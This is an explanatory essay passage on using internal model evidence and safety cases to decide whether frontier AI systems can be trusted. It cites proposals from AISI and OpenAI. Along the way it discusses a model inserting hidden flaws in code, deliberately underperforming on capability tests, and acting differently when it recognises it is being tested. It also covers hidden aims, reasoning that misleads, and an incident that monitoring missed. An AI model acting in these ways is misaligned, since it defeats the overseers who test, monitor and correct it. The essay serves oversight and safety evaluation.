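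If an AI system's decision could lead to a failure that is catastrophic, irreversible and impossible to recognise in time, neither outside tests nor present methods for studying internals seem good enough to justify relying on the system. An audit might reveal a reason to reject it, but finding no problems wouldn't justify using it. The only responsible option may be not to let an AI system make that decision.

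### When people use a system for something new

In principle, people can learn more about untested cases from internal evidence than from testing. For example, someone who had tested the small clock-addition network on half of the possible pairs of numbers could use the dial explanation to predict its answers for the other half, since the same calculation produces them all.

This prediction requires an almost complete explanation, which nobody has for a large model. Partial explanations can still suggest where a system is likely to fail. If a program turned out to depend on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, staff at hospitals with different labels should test it on their own images. Testing would also reveal problems unrelated to the label. Until they have the results, staff can limit the program's use to machines like those in the original studies.

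A local test is impossible when the new use is too long or too unusual to rehearse. A developer might have tested a model on tasks lasting a few hours and want it to work unsupervised for a month. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training had shaped Mythos 5's answers to direct questions better than its conduct in long, difficult tasks. If they are right, good behaviour in short conversations is weak evidence of how a model will behave over a month of work. Researchers could compare the model's activations in the two settings to see whether the patterns that make it refuse a harmful request in conversation also appear and have an effect late in a long task. Finding that the patterns had disappeared would be useful evidence. But the developer could also extend the tasks gradually, first to a day and then to a week, and have people examine the results at each stage. That takes longer,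 but it tests long tasks directly and doesn't depend on anyone having identified the right patterns.

### What should a safety case contain?

Developers have started to collect evidence about models in documents called safety cases. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* defines a safety case as an organised argument that an AI system is safe to train or use in a specific setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives nuclear power and aviation as examples. That second paper distinguishes safety cases, which are about one system, from the general safety frameworks that many AI companies have published to describe how they manage risk. A company can use a safety case to decide whether to release a system, and a regulator can use it to judge whether the system meets safety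 requirements.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but that new and complex behaviour at each level of ability makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which models misbehaved.

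OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, introduces safety cases as evidence-based arguments. It requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release. Separate reviews make sense because evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. For instance, a test in a sealed environment provides little evidence of what a model will do with an employee's passwords.

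The evidence a safety case needs depends on its argument. Suppose a company wants a model to edit its software and has to show that the model won't insert hidden flaws. It could argue that the model can't insert them, that the company would catch them, or that the model wouldn't try.

To show that the model can't insert such flaws, the company can test whether it succeeds when told to. This argument fails if the model deliberately does badly, so the testers have to show that they got its best work. The argument also becomes less plausible as models become more capable. To show that it would catch the flaws, the company can have staff plant some and count how many the reviewers find. This test doesn't require knowing anything about the model's aims, but the planted flaws have to be as subtle as the model's own would be.

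Internal evidence matters most when a safety case relies on the claim that the model wouldn't try to cause harm, because a model's good behaviour and its written reasoning can both mislead. The company should report how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and give separate results for the tests it didn't seem to recognise. It should disclose whether training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. If auditors examined the model's internals, the safety case should include what they looked for. It should also include how often the same auditors had found hidden aims that other people had planted in models, including in trials where the auditors didn't know whether there was one to find. The company should also describe every incident in real use, particularly those that monitoring missed.

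For now, companies should rely mainly on the first two arguments wherever they can, because nobody can yet establish a model's aims with much confidence. If models become too capable for those arguments to work, companies will have to rely more on the third, and better evidence from inside the model will matter much more than it does today.

The company that writes the safety case usually wants to release the model, so it has a conflict of interest much like that of Guerrero's experts. Outsiders therefore need enough access to dispute its conclusions. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses, and AISI arranged to share the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A safety case should also state in advance which findings would make the company withdraw the model. Otherwise the company's managers may treat each new incident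 as an exception and continue to argue that the model is safe, whatever it does.
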